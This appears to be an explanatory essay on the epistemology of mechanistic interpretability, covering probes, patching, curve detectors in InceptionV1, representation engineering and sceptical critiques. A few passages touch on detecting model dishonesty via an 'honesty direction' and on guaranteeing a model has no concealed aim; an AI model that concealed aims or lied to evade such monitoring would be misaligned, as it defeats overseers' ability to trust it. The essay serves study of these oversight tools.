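# Can interpretability be a science when its methods depend on the researcher's hypotheses?

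## What researchers can see inside a neural network, and what they must bring to it

Interpretability is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what happens inside a trained neural network. A neural network is a large mathematical function that takes in numbers representing a text, an image or some other input, passes them through several stages of simple arithmetic, and produces numbers representing an answer. People choose the layout of the arithmetic, but training sets the constants in it, called weights or parameters, so no engineer has a reason in mind for any particular weight. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, the weights of a language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, start out random. The model tries to predict the next word of a text, a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right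 word slightly more likely, and the cycle repeats trillions of times. The finished model can have billions or even trillions of weights.

Anyone who has a neural network's files can read every weight and record what every internal component outputs on any input. Quanta Magazine compares this to having a perfect map of a person's brain along with an electrode on each nerve cell. People often call such a network a black box, but the phrase can mislead, because it ordinarily means a sealed device whose inputs and outputs are all one can see. Researchers lack an account of what the numbers inside the network mean. Even with the complete list of weights, they can't predict the model's answer to a new question without running it.

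*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) proposes a practical standard for understanding a neural network's decisions. A person meets it when they can use knowledge of the network's inner mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling the network more precisely. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that pursues this kind of understanding.

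### A classifier with three neurons

We can introduce the basic terms with an invented network that sorts short film reviews into positive and negative. Its input records which words appear in the review. Between input and output it has one hidden layer, which is a row of three units, or neurons, that all work on the same input. Each neuron has a weight for every word in the vocabulary. It adds up the weights of the words that appear and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. This output is called the neuron's activation, and the list of these numbers for a whole layer is also called an activation. On "A terrible bore", neuron 2 adds 1.1 for "terrible" and 0.8 for "bore", so its activation is 1.9.

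The network's final score is neuron 1's activation minus neuron 2's, and a score above zero means "positive". Neuron 3 has an output weight of zero.

| Review | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A wonderful film" | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| "Superb acting" | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| "The acting is wooden" | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.9 | −1.4 |
| "A terrible bore" | 0.0 | 1.9 | 0.0 | −1.9 |
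| "Not good at all" | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | −0.8 |

This network is easy to follow because each weight in its only hidden layer applies to an English word. The weights in a second hidden layer would apply to neurons 1, 2 and 3, which have no names until someone names them. A large model has many layers, and nearly all of its weights apply to unnamed neurons like these.

Most language models use a design called the transformer, in which the layers share a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream *x*, computes *f*(*x*) and adds the result back, so the next layer reads *x* + *f*(*x*). A course page from the research group Bau Lab credits the idea to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A researcher can read the stream at any depth, but sees only the sum of everything the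 earlier layers have added.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and it need not sit in a single neuron. In the toy classifier, one feature is how favourable the review is. The difference between the two neurons' activity puts all five reviews in a sensible order, from "A wonderful film" down to "A terrible bore". Neither neuron is enough alone, because neuron 1 is active on "Not good at all" and neuron 2 is at zero on both favourable reviews, so it cannot rank them. Many researchers suspect that large networks store more features than they have neurons by letting features share neurons, a hypothesis called superposition. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" sometimes for the property of the input and sometimes for the neuron or pattern of activity that carries it.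 Philosophers call the first the content of a representation and the second its vehicle.

A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable part of the computation. Neurons 1 and 2, with their connections to the output, form a circuit that processes "not good". The word "good" contributes 1.2 through neuron 1, "not" contributes 2.0 through neuron 2, and subtracting the second from the first leaves −0.8.

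### Where the hypothesis comes in

Now suppose that the researcher cannot consult the weights for individual words, as is usual deep inside a large model. The simplest way to find out what a neuron does is to collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they have in common. The two reviews that activate neuron 1 most are "A wonderful film" and "Superb acting". A researcher who stops there may label the neuron "the reviewer liked the film". One who also reads the third, "Not good at all", will prefer "contains a word of praise". The label depends on how many inputs the researcher reads, and also on the collection, because without a phrase like "not good" in it the researcher could not tell which description was right. Even after reading all five reviews, the researcher still has to choose the wording, since other labels, such as "contains an adjective fit for a film poster",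 fit the same evidence.

Sharkey and colleagues warn that this method relies on human prior beliefs, so interpreters may project their own concepts onto a network that uses unfamiliar ones. They give the example of a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person might do such sums by carrying, but the network used a method based on the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect.

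The researcher contributes more to a probe, and that contribution is easier to see. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations to predict some chosen property of the input. To train one for the property "mentions the acting", somebody labels the second and third reviews "yes" and the others "no", and training produces a rule such as "yes whenever neuron 3 is above 0.5". Both the concept and the labels come from outside the network. The person labeling the data has to decide whether "The cast sleepwalks through it" mentions the acting, and the probe learns from that decision. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that probing can only find concepts that somebody was already looking for and had defined sharply enough to build a good dataset.

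In an intervention, the researcher changes an activation or a component and observes the output. Setting neuron 2 to zero on "Not good at all" raises the score from −0.8 to 1.2 and flips the verdict. Setting neuron 3 to zero changes no score, so the classifier's verdicts do not depend on the number that the probe found. Researchers can also copy an activation from one input to another, which they call patching. Copying the 1.9 that neuron 2 gives for "A terrible bore" into the run on "Superb acting" lowers the score from 1.8 to −0.1.

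Interventions still depend on what the researcher chooses to compare, though they seem less exposed to the researcher's beliefs because the network's output determines the result. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, the researcher copies activations from the prompt "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is", and looks for components that shift the answer from Paris to Rome. This comparison misses the components that make the answer a city at all, because the answer to both prompts is a city. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the results of such patching can also vary with how the researcher corrupts the input and measures success.

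The same paper points out that before researchers use any of these methods, they choose what to examine, such as neurons, features or circuits, often without noticing that they have made a choice. When the method returns something promising, they tend to assume that the phenomenon is organised at the level they chose. Hu and colleagues want them to treat that level as a hypothesis too. The toy classifier is a small example of why this matters. Someone who looked only at neuron 2 could tell the unfavourable reviews from the favourable ones, but would take "Not good at all" for the harshest of the five. They would have to look at neuron 1 as well to see that the classifier scores it as the mildest of the three complaints.

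### What other sciences do with their assumptions

Dependence on the researcher's hypotheses doesn't disqualify interpretability as a science, since the same standard would disqualify most other sciences. Philosophers call this general condition the theory-ladenness of observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) uses a thermometer to explain the sense in which every observation depends on theory. A doctor can learn something about a patient's temperature from a reading only if certain claims about how thermometers behave are true. If those claims are false, the reading loses its value, whether or not the doctor has ever thought about them.

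Researchers' hypotheses sometimes lead them to dismiss evidence that doesn't fit. In 1875 Arthur Worthington began to study how drops of liquid splash on a hard surface. He drew the splashes he saw by the light of a flash as regular, symmetrical stars. When he began photographing them in 1894, the splashes came out irregular. His old drawings showed that he had recorded lopsided splashes all along and had set them aside as accidents. An interpretability researcher who reports the neurons that are easy to label and leaves out the rest risks doing the same.

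The encyclopedia also describes how scientists have caught such errors. In the early twentieth century, two laboratories disagreed about whether certain elements give off particles under radioactive bombardment. Pettersson's assistants reported seeing faint flashes on a screen, while Rutherford's did not. James Chadwick, Rutherford's colleague, visited Pettersson's laboratory and had the assistants watch the screen while he secretly switched between normal conditions and conditions in which no particle could reach it. They reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both. To expose the error, Chadwick needed only a situation in which the flashes should have been absent, not a theory-free way of seeing. Interpretability researchers can do a similar check with a null model. For example, they can run the same method on an untrained network to see whether the "discovery" appears there as well.

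A theory may even help produce the evidence that tests it. Robert Millikan, who measured the charge of the electron with drops of oil, assumed that charge comes in fixed units and that all electrons carry the same amount. Those assumptions shaped his measurements and how he described his results. But they did not guarantee the outcome, as the philosopher James Woodward has observed, because the drops could have yielded no single stable value. Kosso (1998), in *Observation*, describes an easier case, in which the theories behind an observation are independent of the theory being tested. Physicists who detect gravitational waves lack that independence, since they use models based on general relativity to extract the signal from their data. Among other things, they check whether what remains after the extraction looks like pure noise. If it does not, something may be wrong with the theory.

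An assumption is a problem if it fixes the result in advance, which sometimes happens in interpretability. For example, a probe might multiply each of the three activations by a number, add the products and compare the sum with a threshold. If a researcher trains this probe on the first four reviews in the table, it can reach a perfect score however the reviews are marked, even by coin toss. This is because a plane can separate four points in three-dimensional space into any two groups, as long as the points don't all lie in one plane. A perfect score on those four reviews is therefore no evidence that the network represents anything. A good score on fifty new reviews would be some evidence, because the probe could fail on them.

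Where a hypothesis comes from is a separate question from how it fares when tested. Philosophers usually connect this distinction with Hans Reichenbach, who in 1938 wrote of a context of discovery and a context of justification, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* traces a longer history. Francis Bacon and Isaac Newton thought that following a proper procedure to arrive at a claim also helped to justify it. During the nineteenth century another view spread, that a claim should be judged by its consequences, regardless of how someone arrived at it. If that is right, it doesn't matter to the merit of a neuron's label whether it began as a hunch or came from patient study of the data, and it is no objection to a probe that a researcher came up with its concept. Sharkey and colleagues hold that every description of a component starts out as a hypothesis, and they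 complain that the field has often presented hypotheses as conclusions.

In practice the contexts of discovery and justification run together, and Arabatzis argues in *On the inextricability of the context of discovery* that one cannot fully separate them. They are easy to confuse when labelling a neuron. Neuron 2 activates on three reviews, "Not good at all", "A terrible bore" and "The acting is wooden", and stays at zero on the two favourable ones. The label "the reviewer disapproves" fits all five, but these are the same reviews that suggested it. The label also implies that neuron 2 will stay at zero on a new review, "I could not stop smiling". Instead, its activation is 2.0, because its weight for "not" is 2.0 and the other words add nothing, so the classifier labels a delighted review "negative". "The reviewer disapproves" was therefore wrong, while "contains a negative word" fits all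 six reviews tried so far.

Researchers in every science bring hypotheses to their subject, but interpretability researchers disagree about whether behaviour can refute a hypothesis as clearly in a network with billions of weights as in one with a handful. They fall roughly into four camps. Bottom-up researchers start from the network's parts and ask what each one does. They trust the claims of Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) in *Zoom in* that networks contain meaningful features, that interpretable circuits connect them, and that similar features and circuits recur across models. Top-down researchers start from a concept or algorithm stated beforehand and test whether the network contains it. Sceptics doubt that an account in terms of parts can capture such a complex system, and Hendrycks and Hiscott have accused the field of reductionism, a charge that Williams and colleagues reject.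 Pragmatists, such as the Google DeepMind team that explained its change of course in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, no longer aim to reverse-engineer whole networks. They judge their methods by measurable results on proxy tasks, which stand in for the safety problems they care about.

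## Two ways to begin: from the network's parts, or from a stated hypothesis

Bottom-up and top-down researchers share many tools and agree that a claim about a network should face tests it could fail. They differ over whether to start with the network's parts or with a concept or algorithm stated beforehand.

### Starting from the parts

Olah and colleagues compare the bottom-up approach to early microscopy. Once biologists could see cells, they had a new kind of object to study, and a new science grew up around it. Olah and colleagues thought something similar, if more modest, might happen if researchers spent thousands of hours tracing individual neurons and weights. They worked mainly on InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, including over a hundred breeds of dog.

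Their programme rests on the three claims about features, circuits and recurrence across models. They hold that each feature corresponds to a direction, a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. The toy classifier represented how favourable a review is as such a direction, neuron 1 minus neuron 2. Olah and colleagues called all three claims speculative, and modelled them on three claims that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the other, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues think a strong claim is worth stating even if it may turn out to be as wrong as that one.

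They admitted that their evidence for the claim about different models was anecdotal. They had seen a couple of simple visual features in several image networks, including some trained on photographs of places instead of objects, but had made no systematic comparison. If the claim holds, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features. If it mostly fails, they would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these stop changing every year.

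Olah and colleagues thought interpretability fit uncomfortably well with the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's description of a field that has no agreed objects, methods or standards of evaluation. Some researchers wanted to fix this with benchmarks and others with user studies. To make the work scientific, Olah and colleagues proposed studying a network as a biologist studies an organism, and making small claims about it that observation can refute. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what changes when they edit its weights, and for a small enough circuit they can work out the prediction mathematically. However, such claims explain little about the behaviour of the whole model. Olah and colleagues expected that researchers could eventually break claims about behaviour down into claims about circuits, but they hadn't yet done it.

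### The evidence for curve detectors

Olah and colleagues' most thorough example is a family of ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1. They claim that each neuron responds to curved lines and edges at one orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels, and that together the ten cover the full circle of orientations. They outlined seven arguments for this, and Cammarata, Goh and colleagues developed several of them into experiments in *Curve Detectors* (2020).

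They began with feature visualisation, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the pixels of an image to raise one neuron's activation. For these neurons, the program reliably produces curves, even when the researchers reward it for varied images. This is evidence of what causes the neuron to activate, because the program added everything in the image to excite it. But the method shows only what excites the neuron most, and the neuron might also respond weakly to something quite different.

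So the researchers looked at ordinary photographs. For one neuron, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into four groups: curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way, and images without a curve. He did this without seeing the neuron's activations, so they couldn't influence his labels. When he compared his labels with the activations, the groups separated cleanly, and the images with the highest activations were mostly curves.

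Testing with photographs has its own weakness, because the curves in them belong to objects. Many of the images that activated this neuron most strongly were of clocks, so a clock detector would have given similar results. To rule that out, the researchers used attribution, which divides a neuron's activation among its inputs. Because the neuron's total input is a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, they could calculate how much each one contributed. The contributions came from the curves in the images.

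Next the researchers drew their own curves, without any clocks. Some of these drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Changing the colour or brightness made little difference. The neurons tolerate a wide range of radii and respond a little even to straight edges, so perhaps they respond to any shape with the right orientation. To test this rival hypothesis, the researchers drew angles. The neurons responded most to the angles most like their preferred curve, and more strongly as the corner became rounder. In a separate test, rotating a photograph made one neuron's activation fall while the activation of the next neuron in the family rose.

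The remaining arguments come from the weights. Each curve neuron receives positive weights from simpler curve detectors of similar orientation in the layer before, and these weights lie along the shape of the curve. The weights from detectors of the opposite orientation are negative. In later layers, features for circles and spirals draw on the curve neurons as expected. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then set the weights of a small network by hand, following their account of the algorithm. Its artificial curve neurons behaved approximately like the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations.

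These tests have different weaknesses. A biased collection of photographs can't explain the result with drawn curves, and an odd response to drawings can't explain why the weights form the shape of a curve. Reading the weights requires correct names for the neurons in the earlier layer, but the hand-built network helps guard against a misreading, since neurons built from a wrong account of the algorithm would probably have behaved differently.

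The evidence is weakest for low activations. The neuron that Cammarata studied is active in about 11 per cent of cases, usually only slightly, and many of the images that activate it slightly have no curve according to his labels. *Curve Detectors* therefore weights each level of activation by how much it adds to the neuron's average output. By that measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 per cent. The researchers attributed the rest to noise and labelling errors. They had some reason to suspect the labels, because attribution revealed faint curves in images that Cammarata had marked as having none, and he had started to see afterimages from staring at so many images. But anyone could explain an awkward image by saying that the neuron had detected a curve the human missed. The drawn curves matter partly because nobody has to judge afterwards whether they contain a curve.

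The ten neurons also left gaps in the range of orientations they covered. The researchers knew this and thought that neurons responding to two orientations at once helped to fill the gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) studied the same early layers with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rewrite activations as sums of a few features. It reports additional curve detectors that fill gaps in the family. This supports the idea of a complete family, but it also means that researchers who inspected neurons one at a time had missed some members.

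Cammarata and his colleagues expected to need a week to understand the curve family, but spent months on it. They say that feature visualisation and a set of photographs are enough to show the basic idea of most neurons at a glance. Some labels still required judgement, however. As an example of how subjective interpretation can be, they describe a neuron in a later layer that looked like a curve detector with puzzling responses at two other angles, until photographs suggested that it detects the tops of cups and pans seen from the side.

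Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, describes two approaches to interpretability. Researchers can do "normal science on the network itself", looking at neurons and circuits, watching data flow through them, and using AI agents to test large numbers of explanations. Or they can start with a list of hypothesised features and try to extract them all with increasingly sophisticated training objectives, usually ignoring the original network. In his account, the field began with the first approach and fell back on the second when networks seemed hopelessly tangled. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks researchers misread such examples.

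Cammarata's division differs slightly from the usual one. He groups sparse autoencoders with hypothesised features, although many people would call them bottom-up because nobody tells an autoencoder which concepts to find. "Normal science" is Kuhn's term for work in a field whose members already agree on the basics. Cammarata and his co-authors said in 2020 that interpretability had no such agreement, so his use of the phrase suggests he thinks the neuron can now serve as the common unit of study.

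### Starting from a hypothesis

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, give the main argument for stating a hypothesis first. They regard intuition as the source of good questions, but object that researchers often stop at intuition. Intuitions about simple systems can fail in complicated ones, which they illustrate with the bell curve. In one dimension most of the values lie near the centre, but in many dimensions nearly all of them lie in a thin shell at a distance from it. A layer of a neural network is also a space with many dimensions, so a researcher who pictures it as having only a few may be misled in the same way.

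Pictures make the problem worse, in their view, because a vivid image makes people feel they understand the network even when the image misrepresents it. Their main example is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to the network's decision, such as the ears in a photograph of a cat. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of networks with random ones and found that many saliency methods gave nearly the same maps as before. In many cases the maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. The maps looked sensible because people find edges informative. The random network served as a null model, and many of the methods failed the comparison.

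Leavitt and Morcos have similar doubts about studying single neurons. They borrow a hypothetical case from Ferenc Huszár, in which a neuron responds to images of random static. A program that searches for the neuron's ideal input may arrive at a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the images that excite it. Even a correct label doesn't show that the neuron matters. One well-known neuron in a language model tracked whether a product review was favourable, but when Donnelly and Roegiest disabled it, the network could still judge reviews almost as well. Leavitt and Morcos worry that researchers who browse visualisations may treat them like Rorschach inkblots and see whatever they already believed.

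Their remedy is to make hypotheses exact enough that a result could count against them, and they give an example. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of what networks do is too vague to test. "We should find feature-selective neurons" is testable but weak, since some would probably exist by chance. A better hypothesis is that disabling such neurons will lower the network's accuracy. The strongest version includes the size of the drop, the inputs affected, and a competing hypothesis. If the network relies on single neurons for curves, then disabling curve neurons should hurt its accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. If it relies more on directions spread across many neurons, then removing the curve direction should hurt more than removing any single neuron.

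Leavitt and Morcos list Olah and colleagues among those whose claims rest solely on visualisation or other qualitative evidence. The tests on drawn curves, which produced measurements, seem to contradict this, as does the hand-built network. But their criticism is fair when it comes to the importance of these neurons. None of the seven arguments measures how much worse InceptionV1 gets at recognising round objects without its curve detectors. Removing them would probably have some effect, because later features use them, but the network might have other ways to do the same job.

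### How to compute a direction for honesty

Representation engineering starts from a concept and looks for it in the activity of many neurons at once. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, presented it as a top-down alternative to studying circuits, and applied it to concepts including truthfulness, morality, emotion and power-seeking. They took the idea from neuroscience, where some researchers explain thought by the connections between individual nerve cells and others by patterns of activity across populations of cells. They think the first approach has worked for simple mechanisms but had limited success with complex ones.

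Their basic method, which they compare to a brain scan, has three steps. The researcher designs prompts that should make the model's activity vary with the concept, records the activations, and fits a direction to them. For a concept such as morality, the researcher presents a text, asks the model to consider how much of the concept the text contains, and ends the prompt where the answer should begin. For something the model does, such as lying, the researcher writes pairs of prompts, one that requires the behaviour and one that doesn't. For example, a pair might present the same statement after an instruction to speak honestly and after an instruction to speak dishonestly.

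Suppose a layer contained only two numbers, where a real one would have thousands. The activations, invented here for illustration, might be as follows.

| Statement | Honest instruction | Dishonest instruction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fire needs oxygen" | (5, 3) | (3, 4) | (2, −1) |
| "Paris is in France" | (9, 6) | (5, 8) | (4, −2) |
| "Snow is cold" | (4, 1) | (0, 3) | (4, −2) |

Subtracting one activation from the other removes whatever the two runs have in common, such as the topic of the statement. In all three differences here, the first number goes up by two for every one that the second goes down, so the direction is (2, −1). In real data the differences don't all point the same way, so Zou and colleagues use principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the line along which the differences vary most.

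To score a new activation, the researcher multiplies each of its numbers by the corresponding number in the direction and adds the products. The honest runs in the table score 7, 12 and 7, and the dishonest runs score 2, 2 and −3. Neither of the activation's two numbers could have separated the honest runs from the dishonest ones alone. The first number is usually higher when the model has been told to be honest, but it is 4 in one honest run and 5 in one dishonest run.

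The method needs no true-or-false labels. Zou and colleagues see this as an advantage, especially for concepts that a model might one day understand better than the people labelling its data. But the researcher still chooses which instructions to contrast. The two in the example differ in wording as well as meaning, so the direction could partly reflect the word "dishonestly" or role-playing.

It therefore helps to intervene by pushing the activations along the direction while the model is running and checking whether its answers change as they should if the direction represents the concept. Zou and colleagues tried to increase honesty this way without using labels. They improved accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often lead people and models to repeat common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points over asking the model directly. This is good evidence that their methods identify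 something that affects the answers, but weaker evidence that it is honesty, since making a model more cautious might also make it less likely to repeat a popular error.

Zou and colleagues object that finding circuits takes a great deal of manual work, and they doubt that circuits could explain a whole network even in principle. Some image networks still perform surprisingly well when researchers remove an entire layer, and language models have shown similar resilience. If a computation ran through a fixed sequence of parts, removing one should break it. The resilience therefore counts against a simple picture of one circuit per task, though a network with several redundant circuits might survive the same damage.

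### What each side says the other misses

The main complaint about top-down work, which Sharkey and colleagues make about probes, is that it finds only what somebody was already looking for. For example, a researcher training probes would have had little reason to look for one family of neurons in InceptionV1, which responds to fine detail on one side of an image patch and coarse, blurry patterns on the other. These neurons confused Olah and colleagues at first, who later came to see them as one way for the network to find the edges of objects, especially when the background is out of focus. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* uses them to answer the worry that bottom-up research can only make sense of features that are already intuitive.

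A top-down researcher can also find apparent support for a false hypothesis. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, note that different mechanisms can produce the same observation, so a network can appear to contain the expected algorithm while doing something else. They present bottom-up research partly as a reaction to such results. Its advocates hoped that starting without a theory would keep them from being misled by one.

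Critics reply that bottom-up researchers also start with assumptions, but leave more of them unstated. They choose what to examine, how to disturb it, and which changes in behaviour to record, and then someone interprets the results. With enough freedom in these steps, a researcher can tell a plausible story about almost any neuron. Vilas and colleagues add that researchers usually begin with small networks and easy problems because their tools work there, and assume without guarantees that the same approach will extend to large models.

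Brain research gives some reason to worry about this. Scientists have mapped the neurons and connections of the tiny worm *C. elegans*, but *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) points out that the map alone was not enough to explain the worm's behaviour. Vilas and colleagues report a similar disappointment with efforts to map the connections of the human brain, which were supposed to explain mental abilities by describing the brain's parts. They also say that radical top-down programmes in neuroscience promised too much.

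### Letting each level constrain the others

Both papers draw on the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information. He and colleagues illustrate them with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds numbers. At the algorithmic level, it represents the numbers in some form, such as decimal, and follows certain steps, such as carrying when a column exceeds nine. At the level of implementation, gears or electronic circuits carry out those steps. Knowing one level isn't enough to work out the others, because a register could add in binary instead, and a machine with gears could use the same procedure as one with chips.

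But findings at each level can rule out possibilities at the others, and Vilas and colleagues propose to build interpretability research around these constraints. Their example is factual recall, a language model's ability to complete a prompt such as "The capital of France is". At the top level, they define the task as returning the attribute (Paris) that matches a given subject (France) and relation (capital). Then they set out a possible algorithm, in which the model raises the scores of attributes associated with France, with capitals, and with the two together, then picks the attribute with the highest combined score. That attribute is Paris, because it has all three associations, while Rome has only the one with capitals.

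Between the algorithm and the network, Vilas and colleagues add a level of basic operations. They propose a memory made of pairs, in which one half detects a pattern in the input and the other half outputs the associated information. Earlier studies had found that certain transformer layers can work like this. If the account is right, some of the input weights in such a layer should respond strongly to words for the subject, and the corresponding output weights should promote attributes of that subject. If they don't, part of the account has to change. The researcher may also have to revise the statement of the problem, because a transformer may be unable to solve it in the general form first given.

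Vilas and colleagues think that skipping levels has already caused problems in work on this topic. Researchers had located layers in a language model that seemed to carry factual information, but a later study showed that the location of a fact was not a reliable guide to where one could edit it effectively. Vilas and colleagues suggest that a step-by-step account of what the layers do would "perhaps" have led to a better prediction. They give a firmer example from neuroscience, where scientists had long known which brain circuits take part in processing speech but understood the role of each structure much better once they had a hypothesis about the steps of the computation.

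The curve research already follows this pattern to some extent. The researchers started with neurons, but by the time they drew angles, they had two rival hypotheses and were testing them much as Leavitt and Morcos recommend. Representation engineering explains less of the mechanism. A direction for honesty shows where the model's activity differs between two kinds of prompt, but not how the earlier layers compute that difference.

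Agreement between levels is still not proof, because a researcher can adjust the algorithm and the reading of the weights until they fit each other. Vilas and colleagues therefore also ask for what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls severe tests, which an explanation would probably fail if the mechanism it proposes were absent. They suggest comparing the predictions with those for an untrained model, and trying the methods on systems whose design is already known. The hand-built curve network would be a natural choice for the second test, because its makers chose every weight and know what a correct explanation must include.

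## Is it hopeless to try to understand a neural network?

Bottom-up and top-down researchers both assume that a trained network contains something a person could understand. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt this, at least for explanations built from neurons and circuits, and make their case in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). Their argument has roughly five premises:

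1. A large neural network is a complex system, whose behaviour emerges from weak interactions among a huge number of components.
2. Scientists usually understand such systems through their large-scale patterns, without tracing their smallest parts.
3. A faithful account of a large model's mechanism would be far too long for a person to grasp.
4. A shorter account would leave out the unusual cases, which are often where the risks arise.
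5. More than a decade of research on mechanisms has produced almost nothing of lasting use.

They conclude that the field should get fewer resources, and that anyone planning for AI safety should assume it won't work. They still think networks can be understood to some extent, and they recommend representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop.

### Weather, brains and networks

Hendrycks and Hiscott expect large models to be hard to explain step by step because countless small influences shape their behavior. For the same reason, a driver often can't say why he chose one parking space over the one beside it. Similarly, meteorologists predict the weather without following every molecule in the atmosphere.

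But meteorologists can't measure each molecule or rerun yesterday's weather with one molecule missing. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. He thinks they should be much easier to understand than living things, and biologists seem undaunted by their task.

Chris Olah, the first author of *Zoom in*, has made a similar comparison with neuroscience. A neuroscientist can record only some of an animal's nerve cells, for a limited time, and the next animal has a different brain. Someone studying a neural network can read every neuron and connection, repeat an experiment without limit, and send an identical copy of the network to a colleague who doubts the result. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025)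 adds that researchers can intervene at any point in the network as precisely as they like.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi disagree with Potts on one point, however. They say that networks "aren't built; they're grown", so there is no blueprint to consult. Potts's remaining argument is that networks are closed and deterministic, which is truer of a model than of the products people make with it. A chatbot may search the web, run programs and pass its notes to another model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that explaining the model alone may not explain what such a system does.

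Good access doesn't guarantee understanding either, as the map of *C. elegans* showed. When Jonas and Kording tried neuroscientists' methods on even a simple microprocessor, the methods explained little. Olah's comparison removes one reason for pessimism, the shortage of data, but doesn't show that the data contain an explanation a person could follow.

Hendrycks and Hiscott have a point that large-scale patterns are often more useful than small parts, but the small parts can still be useful. Pressure is a large-scale property of a gas, and physicists understand it better because they know that molecules strike the walls of the container. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that low-level explanations of neural networks may be difficult, or even impossible, to turn into higher-level ones. They treat this as a limit that researchers might overcome.

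### How long would an explanation have to be?

The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes. Hendrycks and Hiscott suppose that a useful explanation should ideally fit in a person's short-term memory, which would limit it to about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. The model is then about a billion times longer than the explanation. They suggest that if a paragraph captured what the model does, engineers could probably have built something far smaller in the first place. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, whom they quote, made a similar point in 2018 about networks that spot pedestrians. If simple rules could do the job, he said, somebody would have solved the problem long ago. Hendrycks and Hiscott say it is only an assumption that networks reason by processes people can grasp.

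This is an assumption, but a paragraph is a very strict limit for an explanation. Nobody can hold all of human physiology in mind, so doctors look up the liver when the liver fails. Parts of a language model may also resemble a telephone directory, which is too long to memorise but easy to understand, because one rule tells you how to use all of it. If a model stores capital cities this way, a complete description would be enormous, but the mechanism would be simple.

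Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a more general reason to expect short explanations. They think that understanding something partly means compressing it. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace a long record of an ideal pendulum's positions. A network that does well on new examples must have picked up regularities in its training data, so there should be regularities inside the network that an explanation can use. They admit that compression isn't enough by itself, since a zipped file is no easier to understand than the original.

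A reader's comment on Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) raises a difficulty with studying one part of the network at a time. To be certain about one behaviour, a researcher has to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network would change the answer, which seems to require understanding the whole network. Doctors also work without this certainty, because they can act on an explanation that is usually right, but such an explanation isn't enough for someone who wants a guarantee that a model has no concealed aim.

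This is also why the premise about unusual cases is the most persuasive of the five. Hendrycks and Hiscott say that much of a model's complexity exists to deal with situations in which no simple rule gives the right answer. They cite the psychologist Bob Rehder, who found that looking for explanations can make learners overlook exceptions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes networks similarly, even though interpretability researchers wrote it. They think networks have some legible structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of increasingly messy rules of thumb. They believe most of the field's successes concern the legible part.

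But the premise applies equally to the alternative that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer. A single direction for honesty compresses the model's activity far more than a circuit does, and there's no obvious reason it would preserve the exceptions. How much detail an explanation can leave out depends on its purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a rough explanation may be enough for steering or monitoring a model, while a guarantee about a critical system needs a much more precise one.

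### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that interpretability depends on an unproven assumption, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong version holds that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence of a certain kind, and the weak version holds that they can understand most of it. The inner workings of such an intelligence must contain an explanation of how it reaches its answers, whether or not it can put that explanation into words. It must also belong to the right "explanatory complexity class", a term Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define. The idea is that minds in the same class could all understand one another, much as any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. The principle assumes that people can take as long as they need and use notes, tools and good teaching.

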